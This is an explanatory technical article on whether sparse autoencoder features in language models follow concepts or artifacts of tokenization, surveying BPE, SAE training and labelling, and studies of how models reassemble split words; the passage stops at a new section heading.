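# Do sparse autoencoder features track concepts or the way text was tokenized?

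## What are dictionary features, and how could tokenization shape them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret directly. Interpretability research tries to make these numbers readable. Since 2023, one of its standard tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features. They, or more often another language model, label a feature by reading the passages where it is active. Labels include "Golden Gate Bridge" and "deception".

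Labels like these describe text as a person reads it, but a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character, or occasionally part of a character. A feature with a conceptual label may therefore track one token, or a quirk of where the tokenizer cut the text, rather than the concept. This difference matters in practice to anyone who hopes to monitor a model for signs of deception.

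### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Many current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression technique from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. Translation systems of the time used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words badly. To address this, the adapted method starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The final vocabulary holds the original characters plus one new symbol per merge. In this version, merges never cross a word boundary, so a token is at most one word long.

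The code in that paper runs ten merges on a tiny corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e–s occurs nine times, so it merges first. Then "es" joins t, and "est" joins the mark that ends a word. The next four merges form "lo", "low", "ne" and "new", and the eighth forms "newest". The ninth completes "low" as a word, and the tenth joins w to i. After all ten, "newest" is one token, while "widest" is three: "wi", "d" and "est".

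English builds both words the same way, from an adjective and the ending "-est". The ending is its own token in the rarer word but part of a larger token in the more common one, and "wi" and "d" have no meaning. The procedure uses only counts. It produced "est" because frequent strings are often meaningful, but nothing guarantees that they will be. Sennrich and colleagues acknowledged that some of their splits produced pieces that nobody could translate separately. They also found leftovers in the vocabulary such as "safeguar", which had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred.

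In non-Latin scripts, a tokenizer can split a single letter. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge pairs that often occur together. An Arabic letter takes two bytes, so if that pair was too rare to be merged, the letter becomes two tokens.

The tokenizer applies its list of merges to new text in the same way every time, so each string has one default way of being split, called its canonical segmentation. The vocabulary usually permits other splits. If it contains "hello", it may well also contain "he" and "llo", and the model could in principle receive either version. Which words get their own token depends partly on the vocabulary size at which the designers stopped merging, such as 32,000 entries.

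Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used that arbitrary stopping point to test whether the way text is cut into tokens affects the trained model. They compared strings that barely made it into the vocabulary with strings that barely missed, reasoning that the two groups are otherwise alike. Having its own token raised the probability a model gave to a string by a factor of about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters, and by up to 17 in small ones. This shows that tokenization affects a model's outputs, but not whether it also affects the model's features.

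### From tokens to features

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as a learned entry that depends only on the token. Each layer then adds to it, using attention to bring in information from earlier positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to transform the information already at the position. This running sum is the residual stream. At "est" in "widest", it starts with information about "est" only, and attention has to bring in the rest of the word from the two previous positions, which researchers call detokenization.

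An SAE takes one such vector and tries to rebuild it. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes an activity fᵢ for every feature i from the vector x, and the decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b are learned numbers, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. Training adjusts them to make this loss small on average:

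L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, and so pushes most activities to exactly zero. (Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty by making activities tiny and directions very long.) Other designs reach sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the K largest activities, and JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold and sets activities below it to zero. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), points out that an inactive feature does not mean that the model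 lacks the information. The information may be in the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

The encoder and the loss use only the current position. As *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the problem, the model builds x from the preceding context, while a standard SAE computes its features independently of those at preceding tokens. Training also usually weights all positions equally.

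A rough calculation shows which features this loss favors. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature, with a direction of length 1, and the model's vectors contain that direction with strength a at a fraction p of all token positions. If no other feature covers it, adding the feature removes an error of a² at each of those positions and adds a penalty of λa. The average loss falls by about p(a² − λa). The benefit therefore depends on how often and how strongly the direction occurs, not on whether it means anything to a person. A common token's direction is both frequent and strong, at least in early layers, where the token's embedding still makes up much of the vector. A topic's direction can also lower the loss substantially, since it may be present at a hundred positions in a row.

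Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, think SAE features track tokens more than concepts. They argue that standard SAEs ignore the order of text and so recover shallow patterns even where the model holds richer structure, citing features with labels such as "Sentence endings or periods". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes much the same argument. This seems plausible, but the wording can mislead, because each vector the SAE receives already carries context from attention. Training on one position at a time limits the benefit of representing that context but doesn't hide it from the SAE.

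### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read through millions of features, so language models do most of the labelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) adopted a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for single neurons. A language model receives passages on which the feature is active, writes a short description, and uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

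The labels for the first five features in their layer 1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The two highest-scoring labels were about the digit 5 (with some personal names mixed in) and the letter W and words that begin with it. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored lowest, at −0.11. The labels about spelling predicted best, which is suggestive, but five features from an early layer prove little.

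Later pipelines follow the same general steps. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 described each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most strongly, each with 32 tokens of context around the active token. A second step tested the description on 100 further examples, half of which did not activate the feature. Labelling and testing 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for testing. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes newer methods in which a language model proposes an explanation, tests it and revises it over several rounds.

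A feature's label can be unreliable because it depends on which examples were chosen. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about the feature and class it as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where such a label was inaccurate. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, described one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model as responding to coding syntax and web development. A passage written to fit that description did not activate the feature, but one written to fit a narrower description, about the programming language Dart and its core library, activated it strongly.

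Tokenization makes labelling mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the 40 passages that activate a feature most strongly all contain the same token and concern the same topic. The labeller can't tell from them whether the feature tracks the token or the topic, and the topic makes a more natural-sounding label. Even when passages vary in subject and wording, the tokenizer splits a given spelling of a word the same way nearly every time, so the labeller can't see whether the feature depends on that split.

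### Early findings on both sides

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of SAE features, found many that follow tokens. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of MLP activations (not the residual stream) from a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Some features fired across a whole kind of text, such as DNA sequences. The researchers were struck by the number of "token-in-context" features, which fire on a particular token in a particular setting, like the word "the" in mathematical prose. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". A feature that fired on every instance of a token in a small dictionary might split into several in a larger one, each tied to its own context.

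Features that combine a token with its context may come partly from the model, since an MLP layer is well suited to computing "this token in this setting". The training loss can also favor them. If a token direction and a topic direction are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate features add a penalty of 2λ wherever the token and topic occur together. A single feature for the combination points along the diagonal with strength √2, so it adds only about 1.41λ. The loss therefore favors combined features when the dictionary has enough room for them.

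As a control, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. The resulting dictionary contained many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. So a single-token feature can arise without any learned computation. Such features may still play a role in a trained model, but finding one is poor evidence that the model has learned something.

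Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual streams of small models with several layers and found features that fire only on apostrophes, on full stops or on "the". The apostrophe features differed by context, with one firing in "I'll" and "we'll" and another in "don't" and "won't".

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues found evidence that features can track concepts rather than tokens. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, and reported features for people, places, errors in computer code and several safety-related themes. Their best-known feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They fed in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, after removing any English in brackets, and this feature had the highest average activity of all features in every example. Russian, Korean and Greek text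 shares almost no tokens with English, so no single token can explain the result. The feature also fired on photographs of the bridge.

The researchers chose these features for their straightforward interpretations and said that they were not representative. They could check fairly well that a text was relevant when a feature was active, but they found it hard to measure whether relevant text reliably activates the feature. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a feature can follow a subject across languages. The two studies do not conflict, because a model with one layer has little chance to build anything abstract, while one would expect to find abstract features in the middle of a deep network.

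### Four things a feature may follow

"Token" and "concept" are two ends of a scale. A tokenizer might split the word "unkindness" into "unk", "ind" and "ness".

- A feature that follows a **token** might fire on "unk", and would then also fire at the start of "unknown" if the tokenizer cut that word into "unk" and "nown".
- A feature that follows a **word** fires on "unkindness" whether it arrives in one piece or three, and stays silent on "cruelty".
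- A feature that follows a **morpheme**, the smallest part of a word with a meaning or grammatical function, might fire on the suffix "-ness". It should find the suffix in "darkness" even if "darkness" is a single token, and should ignore the same four letters in "harness".
- A feature that follows a **concept** fires on "unkindness", on "cruelty", on "she treated him badly" and on a Serbian translation of any of them.

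Some researchers use "concept" less strictly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, define a concept as any qualitative characteristic that a text may or may not have, specified by a description in ordinary language. Their examples include the Byzantine Empire and "something that ends in 'it'". This definition suits people who want to discover patterns of any kind, but it is too broad for the question of tokenization because it counts patterns in spelling as concepts, as well as patterns in meaning.

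A token-bound feature is one whose activity depends on which token or short run of tokens is present. Such a feature can still be meaningful. Common words are usually single tokens, and a reader can learn something about a text from a feature tied to the token "Paris". But that feature may miss the city when it is written as "PARIS" or "the French capital", and it may fire on the name "Paris Hilton".

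A tokenization artifact is, more narrowly, a feature that would behave differently if the same string were split into tokens differently. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, which encodes computer data as letters and digits. One feature fired on letters in base64 strings and another on single digits. The two predicted similar continuations, except that the digit feature gave far less weight to another digit. The researchers reasoned that the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token cannot be followed by another digit. They called this "likely an artifact of tokenization". A tokenizer that always kept digits separate would remove the reason for this difference. They found a similar pair of features in Arabic text where the tokenizer had split a letter in two, with one feature firing on the first half and the other on the second.

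Both features are useful. The digit feature captures a real regularity in the stream of tokens and improves the model's predictions. Calling it an artifact means only that this regularity comes from the tokenizer, not from base64 itself.

The counterfactual could mean giving the same model the same string split into different tokens, or training the model with a different tokenizer. Lesci and colleagues study the second version. They prove that the tokenizer would not affect the probabilities a perfect model assigns to strings, since it would give each string its true probability however it was split. The proof covers only outputs, and some internal activity would presumably still differ, because even perfect models with different tokenizers would have to predict different next tokens at different places. Any model's features therefore probably reflect tokenization to some extent.

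### Manipulations that tell the levels apart

Observing a feature on ordinary text seldom shows whether it follows the token, the word or the topic, because the three tend to occur together. Experiments separate them by changing one and holding others fixed. There are five main ways to do this.

The most direct test for a tokenization artifact is to keep the string the same and change the token boundaries. For example, the model receives "hello" once as a single token and once as "he" and "llo". The characters, words and meaning are identical, so any change in the features is due to the new boundaries. However, training normally includes only the canonical tokenization, so a feature may stop activating because the input is unfamiliar. This experiment alone cannot separate that effect from real dependence on the token. The number of token positions also changes, so the experimenter must choose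 which ones to compare.

One test keeps the language the same and changes the script. Serbian suits this especially well because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and fixed rules convert one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, notes that the tokenizer produces entirely different tokens for the two scripts. A feature that fires on both versions of a sentence is therefore hard to explain by tokens, but one that fires on only one version is harder to interpret because the characters, the token boundaries and the amount of training text all differ between scripts. The comparison is even worse for most languages not usually written in the Latin alphabet, because models rarely encounter them in Latin letters.

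Paraphrasing or translating a text changes its words while largely keeping its meaning, so a feature that still activates after both is reasonable evidence that it tracks a concept. If the feature stops activating, the result is ambiguous, because new words bring new tokens, and a feature tied to either the old word or its tokens would stop. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning slightly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase 300 sentences and asked native speakers to check the results. They accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases unchanged but only 71 percent of the Serbian ones, though most of the corrections were small. Even a feature that keeps activating may not track the concept, because it may be responding to a name or number that the paraphrase kept.

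*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features change when a word's meaning changes but its token stays the same. The researchers collected 1,112 pairs of contexts for words that are a single token in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The word keeps the same sense in half of the pairs and changes sense in the other half, as "space" does between astronauts and the gap in someone's teeth. They checked whether the most active feature at the word changed when, and only when, the sense did. Features separated the senses better from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers onwards.

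A token-in-context feature can pass this test, although a purely token-bound one cannot. For example, a feature for the word "space" in texts about astronauts would do very well but might never fire on "beyond the atmosphere". High scores can also be misleading. An SAE with random activations reached the best possible score for telling different senses apart because it hardly ever activated the same feature twice.

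**Replacing the tokenizer** and training a second model on the same text comes closest to the full counterfactual, because each model learns from text split by its own tokenizer. This takes a lot of compute, and the comparison is indirect because the second model needs its own SAE, whose features must then be matched to those of the first. Some mismatch will appear even if the tokenizer makes no difference. When Bricken and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random starting point, a typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other. Any mismatch between models with different tokenizers has to be compared with that baseline.

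The right test for a feature depends on what its label is meant to describe. Lamsiyah and colleagues remark that "a lexical feature need not survive word substitution". If a feature does not activate on "unkindness", that is evidence for the label "the word 'cruelty'" but against the label "cruelty" when it refers to the concept.

### Measuring overlap between two texts

Several of these experiments compare whole sets of active features, and the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap. Write A for the set of features active in one text and B for the set active in the other. The overlap is the number of features in both, divided by the number in at least one:

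J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two texts each have 60 active features and share 44 of them. Together they have 60 + 60 − 44 = 76 different features, so their overlap is 44/76, or about 0.58. This is lower than the fraction of each text's features that are shared (44/60, or about 0.73) because the denominator counts the unshared features from both texts.

An overlap score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some features fire on almost any Serbian sentence, or on almost any sentence at all. Across five models, Karne found an average overlap of 0.58 for the same Serbian sentence written in its two scripts, and a baseline of 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. If each sentence had 60 active features, an overlap of 0.28 would mean about 26 in common. Only the overlap above the baseline can reflect shared content.

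The measure also ignores how strongly a feature fires, so one that barely clears the threshold counts as much as the strongest. A score of 0.58 can also come from very few features. The SAEs in Karne's study of labels had only about 10 to 20 features active at a time, and two sets of 15 with 11 in common give 11/19, or 0.58.

Both of Karne's studies read the features at the last token of each text, where the model has processed the whole sentence. If both sentences in a comparison end in a full stop, any feature that tracks the full stop will be in both sets. An unrelated sentence with the same final punctuation will share those features too, which makes it a much fairer baseline than one that ends differently.

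## How does a language model put split words back together?

If a tokenizer splits a word, a feature can track the whole word only where the model has combined the pieces. Models mostly combine them in their early layers, and the combined representation appears at the word's last token. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the layer and token positions its input comes from.

### One split word, step by step

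Suppose a tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", and also splits "vegetarian" just before "arian". The vector at "arian" then starts out the same in both words, apart from any information about position.

Attention then brings in information from the first piece, "Libert". Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At "arian", a head computes a query from that position's vector and compares it with a key from every position so far. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's content the head adds to the residual stream at "arian". If "Libert" matches well, the vector at "arian" then carries information about both pieces.

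The MLP, also called the feed-forward layer, can respond to this mixture in a way it wouldn't respond to either piece alone, and it adds a vector that helps represent the whole word. After a few layers, the vector at "arian" resembles the one the model would have computed if "Libertarian" had been a single token. Later layers can use this vector, for example to predict that "Party" comes next.

The model puts a word together at its last piece because attention in these models only reaches earlier tokens. "Libert" can't receive anything from "arian", and the text could still continue as "Libertine". The same holds for names of several words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. A model can't add facts about Seattle at "Space", because the next word might be "Jam" or "Station".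 There are exceptions, such as the Eiffel Tower, which "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify.

The idea of detokenization comes from a 2022 study of individual neurons. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), that study found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian". Other early neurons fired at the ends of famous names and compound words. Some neurons in late layers did the reverse. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps a model write "straggler" piece by piece.

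These were examples rather than measurements. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a more systematic search for neurons that fire on a particular compound but not when either half is paired with something else. It found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly. The paper proposes that early layers build a "pseudo-vocabulary" of common token sequences. There are far too many of these for each to have its own neuron, so the model would represent them with combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated sequences. SAEs are designed to separate this kind of overlap, so they should find a lot of word-assembly in early layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages of processing: detokenization, building more abstract features, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions.

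### Reading whole words out of the last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the last token's vector comes to represent the whole word. Most of their experiments used Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta.

The first experiment tested whether the model's activity distinguishes words from nonwords. It used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then labelled each vector of activity as a word or a nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13. Its mistakes were fairly reasonable. For example, it took "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "nonwith" for a word.

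The classifier might have been detecting common token sequences rather than words. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61 percent. This supports their view that the complete word matters but doesn't settle the question, because the last position also carries information from one more token, which is further evidence about which tokens occur together.

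In the next, more direct experiment, the researchers took words that are normally single tokens and split them at random into two to five pieces, so that "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". They checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the input embedding of the original word than to that of any other token. This held for more than 80 percent of words at layer 15, and for 93.2 percent in at least one layer. When typos caused the splits, the figure peaked at about 40 percent.

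Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one run of the model into another prompt so that the model's output shows what the vector encodes. They inserted the vector of each word's last token into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word correctly in 64 percent of cases. For 22.6 percent of the words, it did not produce the correct word with a vector from any layer.

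The best layer is around 15 by one method and 5 to 7 by the other. The difference probably comes more from the methods than from the words. Matching an input embedding and being usable in a new prompt are different requirements, and a vector may meet one many layers before the other. The words that Patchscopes missed could also be present in a form it can't detect. So there is no single layer at which a word becomes "available", although by both methods it isn't there at the start.

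Kaplan and colleagues also studied how the model assembles the word. In 5,571 two-token words, the last token attended strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2, more than single-token words attended to the token before them. From layer 3 on, it attended less than single-token words did. The MLPs seem to do the assembling from about this layer. The researchers split words such as "eating" into a stem and a suffix, found the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, and removed them. Retrieval fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

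That result is slightly circular, because the researchers used the same measure to choose which outputs to remove and to score the damage. To avoid this problem, a second test scored the model's answers instead. The researchers split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy was 88 percent with nothing removed, 74 percent when they removed random outputs, and 41 percent when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name, so the model evidently uses those outputs.

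They describe the process as retrieval from an "inner lexicon", which they take to be larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to progressively assemble the beginnings of a word before the full word, so there are intermediate units between token and word. An SAE might have features for those units too.

### The pieces become harder to find

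As a representation of the whole word forms at its last token, information about the separate tokens becomes harder to recover there. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to identify nearby tokens from a single vector in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. One probe predicted the token at the current position, and others predicted the tokens one, two or three places back. They then tested the probes on the last tokens of names and multi-token words, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

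At these positions, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. Other positions did not show the same drop. The researchers call this erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces information about the tokens with a representation of the word.

Erasure has also been used to list the words that a model treats as units. A sequence scores higher if probes become less able to identify the tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and lower if they become less able to identify tokens outside it. On 500 Wikipedia articles, about 45 percent of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were words or names, though others were plausible units such as "gold medalists". So although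 erasure is a clear tendency on average, it is not a reliable way to detect individual words.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the model has lost the information about a token. The model may have moved it to a direction that the probe, trained on ordinary text, doesn't use. Whether the information was lost or moved matters less for SAEs, because their encoders also read fixed directions. A feature that detects "astern" at layer 0 might not activate at the same position in layer 9, even though the token is still in the input.

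### Predicting attention from the weights alone

The experiments so far require running a model on chosen words, and the choice could affect the result. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by analysing the weights of GPT-2 small directly. In this model, the input to the first attention layer at position i depends only on which token is there and on the position itself:

xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) / σᵢ

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, pᵢ is a learned vector for the position, and σᵢ rescales the sum. For each head, the attention score from position i to an earlier position j is

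sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + b xⱼᵀ

where the matrix W and the vector b come from the head's weights. Inserting the first formula into the second and multiplying out gives six terms. The most important one for detokenization is eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ), which measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, whatever their positions. Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for any pair in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens without giving the model any text.

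GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" one letter earlier than the 2022 model's did, into "Liber" and "tarian". When the researchers fixed "tarian" as the current token, "Liber" scored highest in head 4. For "iens", the top two tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" also scored high for "Jackson". These heads match tokens that go together in text, whether or not they are parts of the same word.

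To measure this across the vocabulary, the researchers compared the scores with how often pairs of tokens occur next to each other in a large collection of web text. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Some heads fell below 0.5. Head 1, for instance, mostly gives its highest scores to earlier copies of the current token, which doesn't help join different pieces.

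The two terms that involve only position favor nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and the other oscillates but also peaks close by. Together with the token term, they direct attention to tokens that are both related and nearby, as reassembling a split word requires.

This is good evidence that the first step is built into GPT-2's weights and isn't an artefact of the chosen examples. But it covers only attention in the first layer, and can't show that the model then forms a representation of the whole word. The model shouldn't merge a single-token word with the tokens near it, and Kamoda and colleagues don't know how it switches the mechanism off in such cases.

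### Locating the process by patching

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed account of the mechanism so far. They took words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole and forced them into two pieces. At layer 30, near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. They call the cosine similarity of the two vectors "canonicity". A value near 1 means the model has reassembled the word in its usual form.

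Canonicity is closely related to whether the model predicts the same next token after a split word as after the intact word. The most likely next token was the same for 78 percent of splits in the fifth with the highest canonicity, but for only 24 percent in the lowest fifth. Predictions can depend heavily on where the word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", the model's predictions are almost the same as after "advanced". After "advance" + "d", which looks more sensible to a person, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

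Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of splits that share one piece, where one split succeeds and the other fails:

- "po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err" + "or" only 0.48. The last piece is the same, so the difference has to come from what attention brings over from the first.
- "fo" + "lder" reaches 0.94 and "fo" + "od" only 0.51. Here the first piece is the same, so attention brings over nearly the same information, and the difference has to arise in how later components combine it with the last piece.

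The experiment used activation patching, which copies one component's activity from the successful run into the failed one. If the failed run then moves towards the word from the successful run, that component carried relevant information. For the 6,409 pairs that share their last piece, copying the output of attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53 percent of the gap. For the 6,254 pairs that share their first piece, copying that attention output closed only 1 percent, while copying the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53 percent. So attention transmits information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

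Attention at this layer also carries information between ordinary words, so the experiment included a control with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that applies to both cases, the attention patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8 percent for split words. Three heads accounted for most of the effect. Their output is only weakly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (average cosine 0.053), so attention alone doesn't produce a complete representation of the word.

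When Busigin and Pinter scaled the layer 1 MLP's output up from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude, contrary to Kaplan and colleagues, that the MLP composes the word continuously and doesn't retrieve it from a store of separate entries. This seems too strong. If the MLP did look up a stored vector, scaling that vector would also have a smooth effect, so the experiment can't easily distinguish the two accounts. The patching results don't depend on which account is correct.

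Words split into more pieces take more layers to put back together, but not many more. For two-piece words, the last position held enough information by the end of layer 2 to close 80 percent of the gap. Three-piece words took until layer 5 and six-piece words until layer 6. The middle pieces help by relaying information from the first piece towards the last.

Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers needed varied with how the model represents position. Rotary encoding, which most recent models of this kind use, makes attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens. The six models with rotary encoding needed 1 to 5 layers. The five with learned absolute positions, where each position has its own vector as in GPT-2, needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a third scheme, fell in between.

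Twelve models is a small sample, and all five with learned positions also use GPT-2's tokenizer. Comparing GPT-J with GPT-Neo suggests that the tokenizer isn't responsible. Both use that tokenizer and were trained on the same data, but GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, reached the 80 percent mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which has learned positions, reached it at layer 5. The two models also differ in size, which could also explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter suspect that learned positions make it harder for a head to pick out the preceding token, but haven't tested this.

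GPT-2's slow progress is compatible with the weight analysis, which found suitable heads in its first layer, if GPT-2 begins early and finishes late. The two larger versions of GPT-2 in the patching study closed only 2.3 percent of the gap by the end of layer 1 and reached 80 percent at layer 7.

Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether the model would successfully reassemble a split word. The probe uses a single direction, the difference between the average vectors for successes and failures. For Llama2-7B at layer 2, its AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. This task was easier than classifying every case, because the researchers left out the middle 60 percent and kept only clear successes and failures.

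These results cover only common words that the researchers split artificially. Rare words and names, which the tokenizer always splits, have no intact version to compare with. The best evidence for those is still the Patchscopes experiment, which failed to recover about a fifth of the words.

### What an SAE can find at each layer and position

An SAE applied at the "Libert" token can't detect the whole word at any layer, because no information from "arian" reaches that position. At best it detects the piece "Libert" or the model's prediction of how the word will continue. At the "arian" token, an SAE mostly detects the piece "arian" in the first layer or so, but it can detect the whole word a few layers later.

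The number of layers needed to reassemble a split word varies between models. Llama2-7B has mostly reassembled a two-piece word by layer 4, but GPT-2 Large does much of this after layer 4. Comparing features at the same layer number, or even at the same relative depth, may therefore mean comparing words in one model with fragments in another.

The position where a feature is active also affects its label. A feature for the word "Libertarian" would be active at "arian", so a language model labelling it would have "arian" marked in every passage it was given, and might reasonably label it a suffix feature. The labeller could correct this mistake using the full set of passages, as long as it accounted for the absence of "vegetarian" from them.

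Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, show that SAE features at the last token of a name can indicate whether the model knows about what it refers to. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some features fired almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best worked across all four categories. One known-name feature fired on "Michael Jordan", while an unknown-name feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented player "Wilson Brown".

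"Wilson" and "Brown" are both common, so a feature tied to either token could hardly have picked out the unknown player. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also changed the model's behaviour: it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, far more than it normally did. The features separated known from unknown names best from around layer 9 of 26, well after the depth at which Gemma 2 2B reassembles short words in the patching study. The model seems to reassemble words first, then build more abstract features from the result.

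Tokens also matter after the early layers. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two sets of attention heads that copy text from earlier in a prompt. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", the next token to write, while concept heads attend to "ane", which completes the word. Disabling the concept heads harmed translation and the recall of synonyms but left word-for-word copying intact. With the token heads disabled, models could no longer copy nonsense, and they paraphrased sentences they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

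A single vector can hold both kinds of information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on Llama-2-7b's vectors at the last token of each word. With the raw vectors, the nearest word was correct 47 percent of the time. When they used the concept heads' weights to pick out the part of each vector that those heads read, accuracy rose to 80 percent. They used the token heads' weights to pick out a different part, which worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

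This doesn't contradict the erasure result, because a word's spelling is different information from the tokens it was split into. But it means that an SAE at the right layer and position can still find features for spelling as well as meaning, and both would describe the model accurately. Many features also remain tied to tokens well past the early layers. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activate most features even at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Token features probably become more common again near the output, since the model has to turn words back into tokens to write them.

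### Is a reassembly feature an artifact?

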